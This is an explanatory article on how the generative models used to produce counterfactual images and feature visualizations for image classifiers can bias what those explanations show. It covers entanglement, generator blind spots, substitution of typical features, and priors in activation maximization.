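# How a generative model used to explain a classifier can shape what the explanation shows

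## Why are generative models used to explain classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". A generative model is a program that produces pictures. Engineers usually build the two separately and for different purposes. To explain a classifier is to find out which visible features its answers depend on. Researchers often use a generative model to draw the explanation, because explanations made without one tend to look like static. The explanation then reflects both the *classifier under study* and the *generator*, which learned what pictures look like from its own data.

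A classifier receives a picture as a long row of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before, and the last layer gives the class probabilities. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights during training, adjusting them until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. A researcher can't tell at a glance from the finished weights whether the zebra probability depends on the stripes or on the grass behind them. But for any unit and any picture, the researcher can compute the gradient, which is how much the unit's activation would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly.

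### Two kinds of explanatory image

A *feature visualization* is an image that someone synthesizes to activate a chosen unit strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic recipe. Start from a picture of random noise, $x_0$. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation $a$ with respect to every pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat:

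$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. The process is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. One of their examples is the output unit for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The finished picture is meant to show what the network responds to when it labels something a bell pepper.

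An alternative is to search a photo collection for pictures that score highly, but a photo alone may not show what caused the response. If a unit responds to a photo of a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, similarly argues that synthesis can separate what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

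A *counterfactual image* is an edited version of a particular input, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts portraits into blond and non-blond. Darkening the hair changes the classification, and so does adding a beard. The first result is expected, but the second gives a developer reason to suspect that the classifier relies on something other than hair colour, provided that the beard reflects the classifier's behaviour.

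### The nearest picture with a different answer

Write $x$ for the original picture and $f(x)$ for the classifier's score, positive for "blond" and negative for "non-blond". Bender and colleagues state the search for a counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\; \text{and} \;\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

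The goal is to find the image at the smallest distance $d$ from the original that the classifier puts in the other class and that lies on $\mathcal{M}$, the *data manifold*, which is the small part of all possible images that resembles real data. Images inside it are "on-manifold" and all others are "off-manifold". Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, call these three requirements proximity, validity and plausibility, respectively.

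A common first step is to soften the problem into a sum that an algorithm can reduce by following gradients:

$$\lambda \cdot L_{\text{pred}}(f(\tilde{x}), y') + D(\tilde{x}, x)$$

The first term measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired class $y'$, the second measures the distance from the original, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Neither term measures closeness to the manifold. We can compute the first term with the classifier and the second by subtraction, but nobody has a formula for whether an image looks like a real photograph.

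Leaving out the manifold can produce an *adversarial example*, an input changed so that the classifier's answer flips although a person sees no relevant difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. An adversarial example meets the first two requirements for a counterfactual very well, because the answer changes and the distance from the original is tiny.

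*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain how tiny changes to a picture can change a classifier's answer. If a unit multiplies the inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, changing the picture by $\eta$ changes the total from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. When every entry of $\eta$ has the same tiny size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, the total grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, with weights that average 0.01 in size, changing each number by 0.007 moves the total by about 10.5, although no single pixel changes enough for anyone to notice. Deep networks aren't linear like this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same effect to occur. They changed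 the answer of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, by changing each value by 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much room a class takes up in the space of all images. They generated many images that a network assigned to one class with high confidence, usually above 90 percent, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. The estimate was over 130,000 for a standard classifier with 150,528 inputs, whereas natural photographs of one kind of thing vary in roughly 20 directions. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the images matched to a string of gibberish took up as much room as those matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

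The count is open to question because each search started from random noise and stopped once the confidence passed the threshold, so some of the variety may be left over from the starting noise. But this is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because a search that starts from noise and follows the classifier's gradient can end at noise that the classifier confidently labels "cat". The bell pepper image from Nguyen and colleagues has the same problem. It activates the unit strongly and CaffeNet labels it "bell pepper", but a person sees only high-frequency speckle.

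The classifier really does respond to these pictures as the search found. But Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that such noise doesn't show a user whether the classifier has picked up the right features for the class. One solution is to train the classifier to resist adversarial changes, because edits that change the decision of such a "robust" classifier tend to look meaningful. However, robust classifiers are often less accurate, and a hospital that wants to understand the classifier it already runs won't learn much from an explanation of a different one.

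### Generators as a stand-in for real pictures

The other option is to restrict the search to realistic pictures. This requires a model that has learned what realistic pictures look like, and researchers have mostly used three types of generator.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. The *latent space* is the space of possible codes. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues describe making a counterfactual by encoding the original picture, changing its code and decoding the result.

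*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which has no encoder in its basic form. A generator network $G$ takes a random code $z$ and outputs a picture. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated pictures and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. If training goes well, the generator turns almost any random code into a believable picture of a face or dog.

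The generator is easy to attach to a classifier because it is, in the words of *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), "simply a differentiable function". The classifier's gradient passes back through the generator to the code, so the search can adjust $z$ while $G$ produces the individual pixels. Nguyen and colleagues describe feature visualizations made this way, with codes of 4,096 numbers. They compare the generator to a painter who can paint many kinds of picture from a description. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce, which keeps out the speckle.

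Diffusion models rest on another idea, one that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, turned into high-quality image synthesis. Take a training picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so the picture fades and noise replaces it. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail, in contrast to older generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step.

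Apart from its sign and scale, the noise estimate also approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture, so removing noise moves the picture towards those that the training data make more likely. To edit an existing photograph, researchers typically add only part of the full amount of noise, then run the denoising steps while using the classifier's gradient to steer the result towards the target class.

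Early counterfactual methods relied on GANs and VAEs. Oueslati and colleagues attribute the later move to diffusion to the unstable training of GANs and the blurry output of VAEs, and *FiRe* (2026), which presents a newer diffusion method, credits the "strong image priors" of diffusion models. Those priors also create a difficulty. No one has access to the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ itself, so the search relies on the *generative prior*, the generator's learned tendency to produce some images rather than others, including any gaps and biases left by its training.

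### Plausible and faithful

*Plausibility* is how realistic or sensible an explanation looks to a person. *Faithfulness* is how far it reflects what the classifier computes. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines both formally. A counterfactual for the target class $y^+$ is plausible if it is a draw from $p(x \mid y^+)$, the true distribution of pictures in that class. It is faithful if it is a draw from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the classifier, with its weights $\theta$, has implicitly learned for the class. The distinction hardly matters if the classifier has learned the class well, because the two distributions then nearly coincide, but it can matter a lot otherwise.

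Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads more than 90 percent of handwritten digits correctly, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The first only minimized the distance from the original, and its result is almost indistinguishable from the 9. The second pushed the classifier towards high certainty and produced something like an adversarial example. The third searched the latent space of a VAE, and its result looks much more like a real 7. The classifier gives all three a high probability of being a 7, so its output can't be used to decide which explains it best. Most people would pick the VAE's 7, but the shape of that 7 also depends on the VAE, a complication that Altmeyer and colleagues call "friction".

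They also scored images like these for plausibility and faithfulness, with lower numbers better. For the same type of small classifier, the VAE's images had the best average plausibility (0.301) and the worst average faithfulness (0.248). Images from their own method, which uses no generator, had the worst plausibility (0.420) and the best faithfulness (0.243). The gap in faithfulness is small, and it vanished for a convolutional network. The score also depends on how one samples from the classifier and measures distance between images, so a difference of 0.005 is weak evidence. Still, the large difference in plausibility did not indicate which images were more faithful.

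### Which model made the change?

Suppose someone uses a diffusion model to edit a portrait until a smile classifier no longer detects a smile. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, note that the denoising may change the hairstyle along with the mouth, so they add a repair step. Without the repair, a viewer might conclude that the classifier judges smiles partly by hair. But the edited portrait could look the same whether the classifier does use hair or the diffusion model changed the hair only because it redraws everything a little.

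Researchers who build these methods know about the problem. Augustin and colleagues hold that information about the target class should ideally come only from the classifier, so they use a diffusion model trained without class labels. This keeps the labels from influencing the generator, but the generator still affects how the new fur or stripes look. Their method also uses a second, robust classifier to clean up the gradients. *Back to the Feature* (2025), a paper on explaining video classifiers, raises the concern that edits guided by such a *helper model* also depend on that model. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a generator based on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and examines how often and how strongly the classifier's guidance conflicts with the direction in which the generator is already moving the picture.

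*Feature Visualization* (2017) noted that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that a viewer may not be able to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the prior. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for medical scans in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A generator may turn a scan that the classifier labels healthy into one that it labels diseased, and they write that such methods "explain one black-box model using another". A new bright patch on a brain scan might mark the classifier's decision boundary, but it might equally come from the generator's prior or be an accident of the search.

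## By what routes can the generator's habits enter the explanation?

A generator learns which features tend to occur together, which are common or rare, and sometimes what each class usually looks like. Any of this can end up in an explanation. The generator may change features the classifier doesn't use, or be unable to draw features the classifier does use. It may replace something unusual in the original picture with something ordinary. If it receives the target class as an input, it may draw that class as it learned it in training instead of following the classifier's signal. Someone could also deliberately train the generator to be biased. A single edited image can show several of these effects.

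### Changing features that the classifier doesn't use

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, trained classifiers to predict hair colour from portraits, then tried to change only the hair. One method they tested, REVISE, uses the classifier's gradient to search the latent space of a VAE. Its edits sometimes changed the person's gender or face, or added makeup. Theobald and colleagues call these results mostly preliminary, because their VAE made the faces blurry.

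One likely route is *entanglement*, a generator's tendency to change one attribute along with another because the two went together in its training data. Face generators link many attributes in this way. For example, *GANalyzer* (Pourramezan Fard, Mahoor and colleagues, 2023) found that StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, links anger with male faces. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the latent code. A handwritten digit has class-related features $c$ (which digit it is) and residual features $r$ (the handwriting style). An ordinary generator's code mixes both, $z = m(c, r)$, so a step that changes the digit will usually change the handwriting too.

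To see how large the effect can be, suppose a portrait has only two features, the darkness of the hair $x_1$ and the fullness of the beard $x_2$. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the generator's training data is 0.8. The classifier uses only $x_1$. The original portrait is at $(0, 0)$, and the classifier's answer flips at $x_1 = 2$.

If the features follow a normal distribution, portraits with $x_1 = 2$ have an average $x_2$ of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, with a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The generative prior therefore pulls $x_2$ towards 1.6, while the requirement to stay close to the original pulls it towards 0. Write $L$ for the *prior strength*, the weight on the first pull relative to the second. The search then chooses $x_2$ to minimize

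$$L \, \frac{(x_2 - 1.6)^2}{0.36} + x_2^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x_2 = \frac{1.6 L}{L + 0.36}$$

This is 0.04 for $L = 0.01$, 0.35 for $L = 0.1$, and 1.18 for $L = 1$. With the strongest of these priors, the edited portrait has darker hair and a much fuller beard, even though the beard has no effect on the classifier.

A different classifier could lead to the same portrait. If it computes $x_1 + 0.59 x_2$ and flips at 2.69, a search for the nearest flip with no prior also gives $(2, 1.18)$. For this classifier the beard matters, because removing it would lower the score to 2 and undo the flip, whereas the first classifier's answer would stay the same. Both classifiers really do give the other answer for that portrait, but seeing what changed in the portrait isn't enough to tell which changes caused the flip.

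Parafita and Vitrià (2019) likewise note in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* that some changes in a counterfactual may appear only because they make the true cause more likely. A viewer can then confuse those changes with the cause.

Parafita and Vitrià want a counterfactual to include whatever the edited feature would itself affect. This partly supports letting the beard change if dark hair and beards go together in reality. But training data also contain correlations with no such link behind them. They built an example from 480,000 computer-drawn pictures of a coloured object in a room. They set each picture's brightness to roughly the average of two numbers, one for the floor colour and one for the wall colour, and discarded every picture whose brightness fell outside a narrow range. A picture with a high floor number was then likely to be kept only if its wall number was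 low, so the two colours became correlated although neither affects the other. A generator trained on the remaining pictures would probably learn to repaint the wall whenever the floor changed.

Parafita and Vitrià avoided this by not using a generator. The full set of pictures contains every combination of colours, shapes and sizes, so they could look up a picture with a new floor and the old wall. For one picture that their classifier got wrong, they varied each feature in turn, and only changing the floor colour corrected the answer. No collection of real faces is complete in this way, so researchers need a generator.

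### Leaving out features that the generator can't draw

Suppose the classifier computes $x_1 + 3x_3$ and its decision flips when the total reaches 3. Since $x_3$ counts three times as much as $x_1$, the nearest point to the origin where the decision flips is $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_3 = 0.9$, at a distance of about 0.95. There, $x_3$ supplies 2.7 of the 3 points. A generator that can't vary $x_3$ has to reach the threshold with $x_1$ alone, so the explanation shows $x_1 = 3$. That point is more than three times as far from the origin, and it hides the role of $x_3$, the main cause of the nearest flip.

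When the explanation leaves out the feature that matters most, the error is harder to notice than an unnecessary beard. The classifier does use $x_1$, so everything that changed in the picture is relevant.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, showed that such gaps are common in GANs. They used a network that labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object to compare 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on outdoor photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences.

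They then checked whether the GAN drew these things badly or not at all, by looking for the closest match it could produce to a given photograph. With a large generator, a poor match may only mean that the search failed, so they searched over inputs to the generator's later layers. These layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so the whole generator cannot produce an image that they cannot. The search recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so large differences from real photographs were unlikely to come from a failed search. In the reconstructions of real church photographs, large human figures were missing, and the GAN had drawn a plausible scene without them.

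Rarity can't be the only reason a GAN omits objects. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the GAN underrepresented people more. Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN can skip things that are hard to draw and still produce pictures of high average quality, but they leave the cause open. Better generators omit less. On bedroom photographs, their measure of the mismatch in objects between generated and real pictures fell from 428 for an early GAN to 85 for a later one and 23 for StyleGAN, compared with about 6 between two samples of real photographs. StyleGAN still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

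Diffusion models have gaps too. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) had four diffusion models generate pictures from the captions of 10,000 real ones. They used a separate network to break all the pictures down into 32,000 visual concepts, then compared how strongly each concept appeared in the real and generated sets. Some concepts nearly disappeared from the generated pictures, including bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Others became too common, such as palm trees, which the church GAN had drawn too rarely, and wood-textured backgrounds.

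The mismatch tended to be larger for concepts that were rare in the real pictures. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that both GANs and diffusion models tend to under-represent regions of the data with few examples. This is a problem for anyone auditing a classifier, because an audit should find strange dependences on uncommon details.

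The gaps also differ between generators. Bohacek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mismatches of two versions of Stable Diffusion, but only 0.41 and 0.46 between the older version and two other models, PixArt and Kandinsky. In one example, Kandinsky failed to draw a pan that the other three drew correctly. Explanations of the same classifier could therefore depend on which generator made them. However, the study can detect only concepts that its measuring network picks up, and it tested pictures generated from captions, whereas a counterfactual method starts from a real photograph and may keep details that the generator would not have produced by itself.

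A more direct test comes from *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents a counterfactual method called StylEx. The method looks for coordinates in a GAN's latent space that change the classifier's answer. The researchers compared a standard GAN with one whose training involved the classifier. The second GAN received the classifier's output as an extra input, and its training penalized it whenever the classifier responded differently to a real picture and to the GAN's reconstruction of it. They then measured how many of 1,000 pictures changed class when they adjusted up to ten coordinates:

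| What the classifier sorts | Standard GAN | GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, with or without a diabetic eye disease | 0% | 100% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Faces, by perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Faces, by perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For the retinal scans, the standard GAN's images were all in the "healthy" class, so no adjustment could produce a diseased eye. The signs of disease are small and local, and standard training does nothing to make a GAN preserve them. For faces, the extra training made almost no difference, presumably because a face generator already reproduces most of what affects perceived age or gender.

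A low number in the table doesn't always mean that features are missing. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten coordinates were too few, but with 40, StylEx could flip 94 percent of the pictures. When a picture fails to flip, the user can at least see that something is wrong. The leaves may be a worse case because the standard GAN flipped more than half of them. The user couldn't tell whether those explanations had left out a sign of disease that the other GAN could draw.

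Generators can also lose fine texture. Theobald and colleagues note that their counterfactuals can show only as much detail as the VAE can generate. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) explains that latent diffusion models first compress a picture with an encoder, then add and remove noise in the compressed version. If a classifier relies on texture that the compression discards, an edit made in the compressed space can't isolate that texture.

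### Replacing unusual features with typical ones

When a generator can't reproduce something, it fills the space with something else. The church GAN filled its pictures with too much earth, river and rock in place of people and cars. Bau and colleagues also gave photographs of other rooms to a GAN trained on bedrooms, and it turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. No classifier guided that change, but if someone had used this GAN to explain a classifier that separates dining rooms from bedrooms, the reconstruction alone might have changed the classifier's output.

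The portrait example shows the same pull. Suppose that a photograph already has $x_1 = 2$ but an unusual $x_2 = -1$, so the person has dark hair and less beard than average. Keep the hair fixed and ask the generator only to reproduce the photograph. Distance from the original now contributes $(x_2 + 1)^2$, and the best value is

$$x_2 = \frac{1.6L - 0.36}{L + 0.36}$$

For $L = 0.01$ this is $-0.93$, close to the original. For $L = 0.1$ it is $-0.43$, and for $L = 1$ it is 0.91, so the person now has more beard than average. A viewer who compared this picture with the original could easily attribute the change to the classifier, even though the classifier was not involved.

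The generator's habits are especially likely to distort edits that call for unusual combinations of features. Parafita and Vitrià discuss how to test whether a moustache affects a gender classifier's answer for a picture of a woman. Celebrity photographs contain few women with moustaches, and training penalizes a GAN for unrealistic pictures. The generator may therefore fail to add the moustache, or may remove features typical of women to make it fit. Removing those features would make the test useless, because their loss could change the classifier's answer. One of the editing models they examined made this edit successfully, but its results got worse as they changed more attributes at once.

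Diffusion models can have similar trouble. According to *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), Stable Diffusion struggles to draw a black-and-white rainbow, although it draws other things well in black and white. One would need such a picture to test whether a classifier recognizes rainbows by colour or by shape.

In medicine, the unusual feature may be the one an auditor most needs to see. Kelly and colleagues point out that a small, medically meaningless change may be enough to make a classifier output "disease", and they argue that an audit should expose this. A generator that has learned what diseased scans look like may draw a realistic tumour instead. The classifier may well output "disease" for that image, and the doctor would never learn that the meaningless change was also enough.

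### Drawing the target class from the generator's own training

Some generators take a class label as input. Cao and colleagues describe counterfactual methods that train the generator with the classifier's predictions as labels. The latent code then holds only the remaining features, such as handwriting style. To make a counterfactual, these methods keep the code and change the label.

This helps keep the handwriting constant, but it doesn't separate the features that cause the classifier's answer from those that merely appear alongside them. If the classifier recognizes zebras only by the grass behind them, the pictures it labels "zebra" will still mostly contain stripes. A generator that learns from those pictures will draw both grass and stripes when it receives the label. A viewer will then probably attribute the change in the classifier's answer to the stripes, although the grass caused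 it. StylEx, which also gives the classifier's output to its GAN, reduces this risk by testing how each coordinate affects the answer. But a coordinate that controlled grass and stripes together would pass that test.

In diffusion models, the class label brings in what amounts to a second classifier. Because the noise estimate doubles as a gradient of log-probability, one can run the model twice on the same noisy picture $x$, once with the label $y$ and once without, and subtract. By Bayes' rule, the difference corresponds to

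$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the direction that makes the picture more likely to belong to class $y$, which is what a classifier's gradient would provide. *CoLa-DCE* therefore calls the difference an implicit classifier score. But the difference reflects what the diffusion model learned about the class and does not depend on the classifier under study.

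*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) uses this implicit classifier to filter adversarial noise out of the real classifier's gradient, by removing the parts where the two disagree. The filter could also remove evidence of a real dependence. For example, if a classifier had learned to recognize horses by a photographer's watermark, but the diffusion model did not associate watermarks with horses, the filter might discard that evidence as noise. Helper models can introduce their own biases in much the same way.

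Cao and colleagues add an optional step, called information injection, that can keep adding features of the target class after the classifier's answer has flipped. They include it because the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place, so an edit that stops as soon as the classifier answers "6" may not look much like a 6.

Their experiment with galaxy photographs suggests where the added features come from. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of the available data, and it reached 81.1 percent accuracy. They then made counterfactuals for it, added them to its training data under their target labels, and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 79.7 percent with counterfactuals made without injection and rose to 82.4 percent with injection. The gain is small, but it suggests that the injected features carried information about galaxies that the weak classifier had not learned. This helps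 improve a classifier but is a drawback when explaining the original one, because features it hadn't learned can't be the reasons for its answers.

### Biasing the generator on purpose

The distortions so far have been unintended, but Theobald and colleagues warn that a malicious user could deliberately train the generative model in a biased way to make the classifier unfair. They don't test this risk. In their system, Clarity, the classifier takes the VAE's latent code as input instead of the picture. It therefore can't use anything the VAE leaves out of the code, and it receives any features the VAE mixes together as a mixture.

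When the classifier is separate from the generator, a biased generator distorts only the explanation and leaves the classifier unchanged. A company whose skin cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious moles could supply auditors with a generator trained only on photographs without rulers. The counterfactuals would show moles changing in colour and shape, just as the generator that couldn't vary $x_3$ produced a large change in $x_1$. Conversely, someone who wanted to discredit a sound classifier could train a generator on portraits in which hair colour and skin colour always change together. An auditor who only checked that the classifier's answer had flipped would not notice either trick.

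## How does the choice of prior change a feature visualization?

A feature visualization usually starts from random noise, whereas a counterfactual starts from a photograph that already determines most of the picture. Nearly everything recognizable in a feature visualization comes from either the unit under study or the *prior*, meaning any preference for some images over others that researchers build into the search. Early priors were simple penalties on noisy pixels, while many later ones are GANs or diffusion models trained on large photo collections. Stronger priors have made the pictures much easier to recognize, but they also leave less of the picture for the unit to determine.

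### Searching for a strongly activating image

*Activation maximization* is the gradient search that turns noise into a feature visualization. The search can target an output such as "bell pepper", a single hidden unit, or the average of a channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture). According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), the search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, and the user has to choose the step size and when to stop. Two searches with the same target can end at different pictures, and a prior affects which ones they find.

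The simplest way to add a prior is to subtract a penalty:

$$\max_x \; a(x) - L\,R(x)$$

Suppose a researcher searches for the image $x$ that maximizes $a(x) - L R(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and $L$ is the prior strength. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x) - L R(x)}$. Even a penalty written by hand therefore amounts to an assumption about which images are likely.

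Suppose that an image mixes a coarse pattern of strength $u$ with a fine texture of strength $v$, and that the unit's activation is $u + 3v$. If the search penalizes both, but fine texture by an adjustable amount, it maximizes

$$u + 3v - \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - \tfrac{L}{2}v^2$$

The best values are $u = 1$ and $v = 3/L$. With $L = 1$, the texture is three times as strong as the coarse pattern, which matches the unit's relative response to the two. With $L = 30$, the texture has a strength of only 0.1, so the picture shows almost only the coarse pattern. This smoother picture is probably easier to recognize, but it nearly omits the texture, which is what the unit mainly responds to.

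### Penalties and frequencies

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues list many hand-designed priors in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Some blurred the picture between steps or penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another, called jitter, shifted the picture slightly during the search, which rules out patterns that work only at one exact position. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such methods and obtained more recognizable images. These priors suppress speckle, but they can also add smoothness that the unit doesn't require.

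A different approach describes the picture as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. Low-frequency waves form broad shapes and high-frequency waves form fine detail. If the search adjusts a number $c_f$ for each frequency $f$, and the strength of that wave in the picture is $s_f c_f$, then a gradient step changes the wave's strength in proportion to $s_f^2$. Setting $s_f = 1/f$ makes a wave of 50 times the frequency change 2,500 times more slowly for the same gradient with respect to strength. Every image is still possible in principle, but the search builds broad shapes first, so it tends to end at a different local maximum.

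*Feature Visualization* used this kind of search, which became one of the most common methods. A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at the value found in a typical photograph and lets the search adjust only the waves' positions. The image therefore always has a photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail, and the unit determines only how the waves line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that both approaches still produce repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on modern networks.

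### A generator as the prior

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a generator $G$. Their search adjusts a code $z$ instead of pixels:

$$\max_z \; a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert$$

The penalty on the code is weak ($\lambda = 0.005$), and each number in the code is also kept within the range typical of real photographs. Most of the prior comes from $G$, which rules out speckle and produces natural colours, sharp textures and whole objects.

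This generator was also closely tied to the classifier. Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, the same network that most of the visualizations were meant to explain. A discriminator pushed the reconstructions towards realism, as in a GAN. Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators trained on different layers while keeping the classifier the same. Those trained on earlier layers typically produced repeated fragments, and those trained on later layers produced coherent objects. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognizable it was. They chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, so their own taste was part of the prior.

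To test whether the generator would work for a classifier trained on different data, the researchers applied it to an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs from the MIT Places dataset. This network has nearly the same design as CaffeNet, but it sorts pictures into 205 types of place. The generator had learned only from ImageNet, which is mainly pictures of objects, yet it produced recognizable scenes for the Places network's units.

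They also compared synthetic pictures of hidden units with earlier results from real photographs. Other researchers had slid a patch across each photograph, recorded where the patch lowered the unit's activation, and asked people to name what the important regions had in common. The synthetic pictures mostly suggested the same themes, but those for one unit that responded to television screens also suggested people on television.

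The Places test shows that the generator can draw more than the object classes of ImageNet, but not that it can draw everything a Places unit responds to. ImageNet photographs contain plenty of kitchens, streets and beaches in the background, and the result counted as a success because the pictures looked like the right places. A picture could still have looked like a convincing scene if the unit depended on something the generator couldn't draw. The generator did draw some things badly, such as the faces of people and animals.

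The generator also worked less well for classifiers with other architectures. Picture quality fell when Nguyen and colleagues moved from CaffeNet to GoogLeNet and fell further for ResNet, although both classify more accurately than CaffeNet. Someone comparing the pictures could wrongly conclude that ResNet had learned vaguer features. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator works better for networks like the one it learned from, but they also note that gradients may pass less well through deeper networks.

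In their most informative test, they examined how much of the visualizations' structure came from the generator. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. Each network had to use the alteration to tell the altered classes from the ordinary ones. They then visualized units from all three networks with the same generator. The visualizations for altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details, while those for ordinary classes often looked normal.

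The prior therefore did not determine these properties. But the alterations covered whole pictures and every example in a class, so we can infer little from them about whether a small or occasional cue would survive. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained CaffeNet on a tenth of its data. It labelled just 20.2 percent of new photographs correctly, yet its units still produced recognizable, though worse, pictures. A recognizable picture is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognizes the object reliably.

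### Diffusion models and the fiddler crab

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text. They ran it in a mode that adds no fresh randomness during denoising, so the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text determine the picture. This let them pass the unit's gradient back through every denoising step and adjust both the noise and the text encoding to raise the unit's activation. As the prior, Stable Diffusion rules out any picture it can't generate and supplies lighting, perspective and a complete scene.

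The starting text is another prior. For each neuron, a separate model listed the objects in the training photographs that activated the neuron most. The search began with the text for the object whose generated pictures gave the highest activation. This makes the search much easier, but it also means the search starts from a theme found in those photographs.

The method can still separate neurons that seem alike. Four neurons in one ImageNet classifier all responded to some kind of water. Each neuron's average activation was between 12.66 and 18.21 on the pictures made for it, but no more than 2.67 on the pictures made for any of the other three. The differences between the pictures therefore mattered to the classifier and weren't just variation in Stable Diffusion's drawings.

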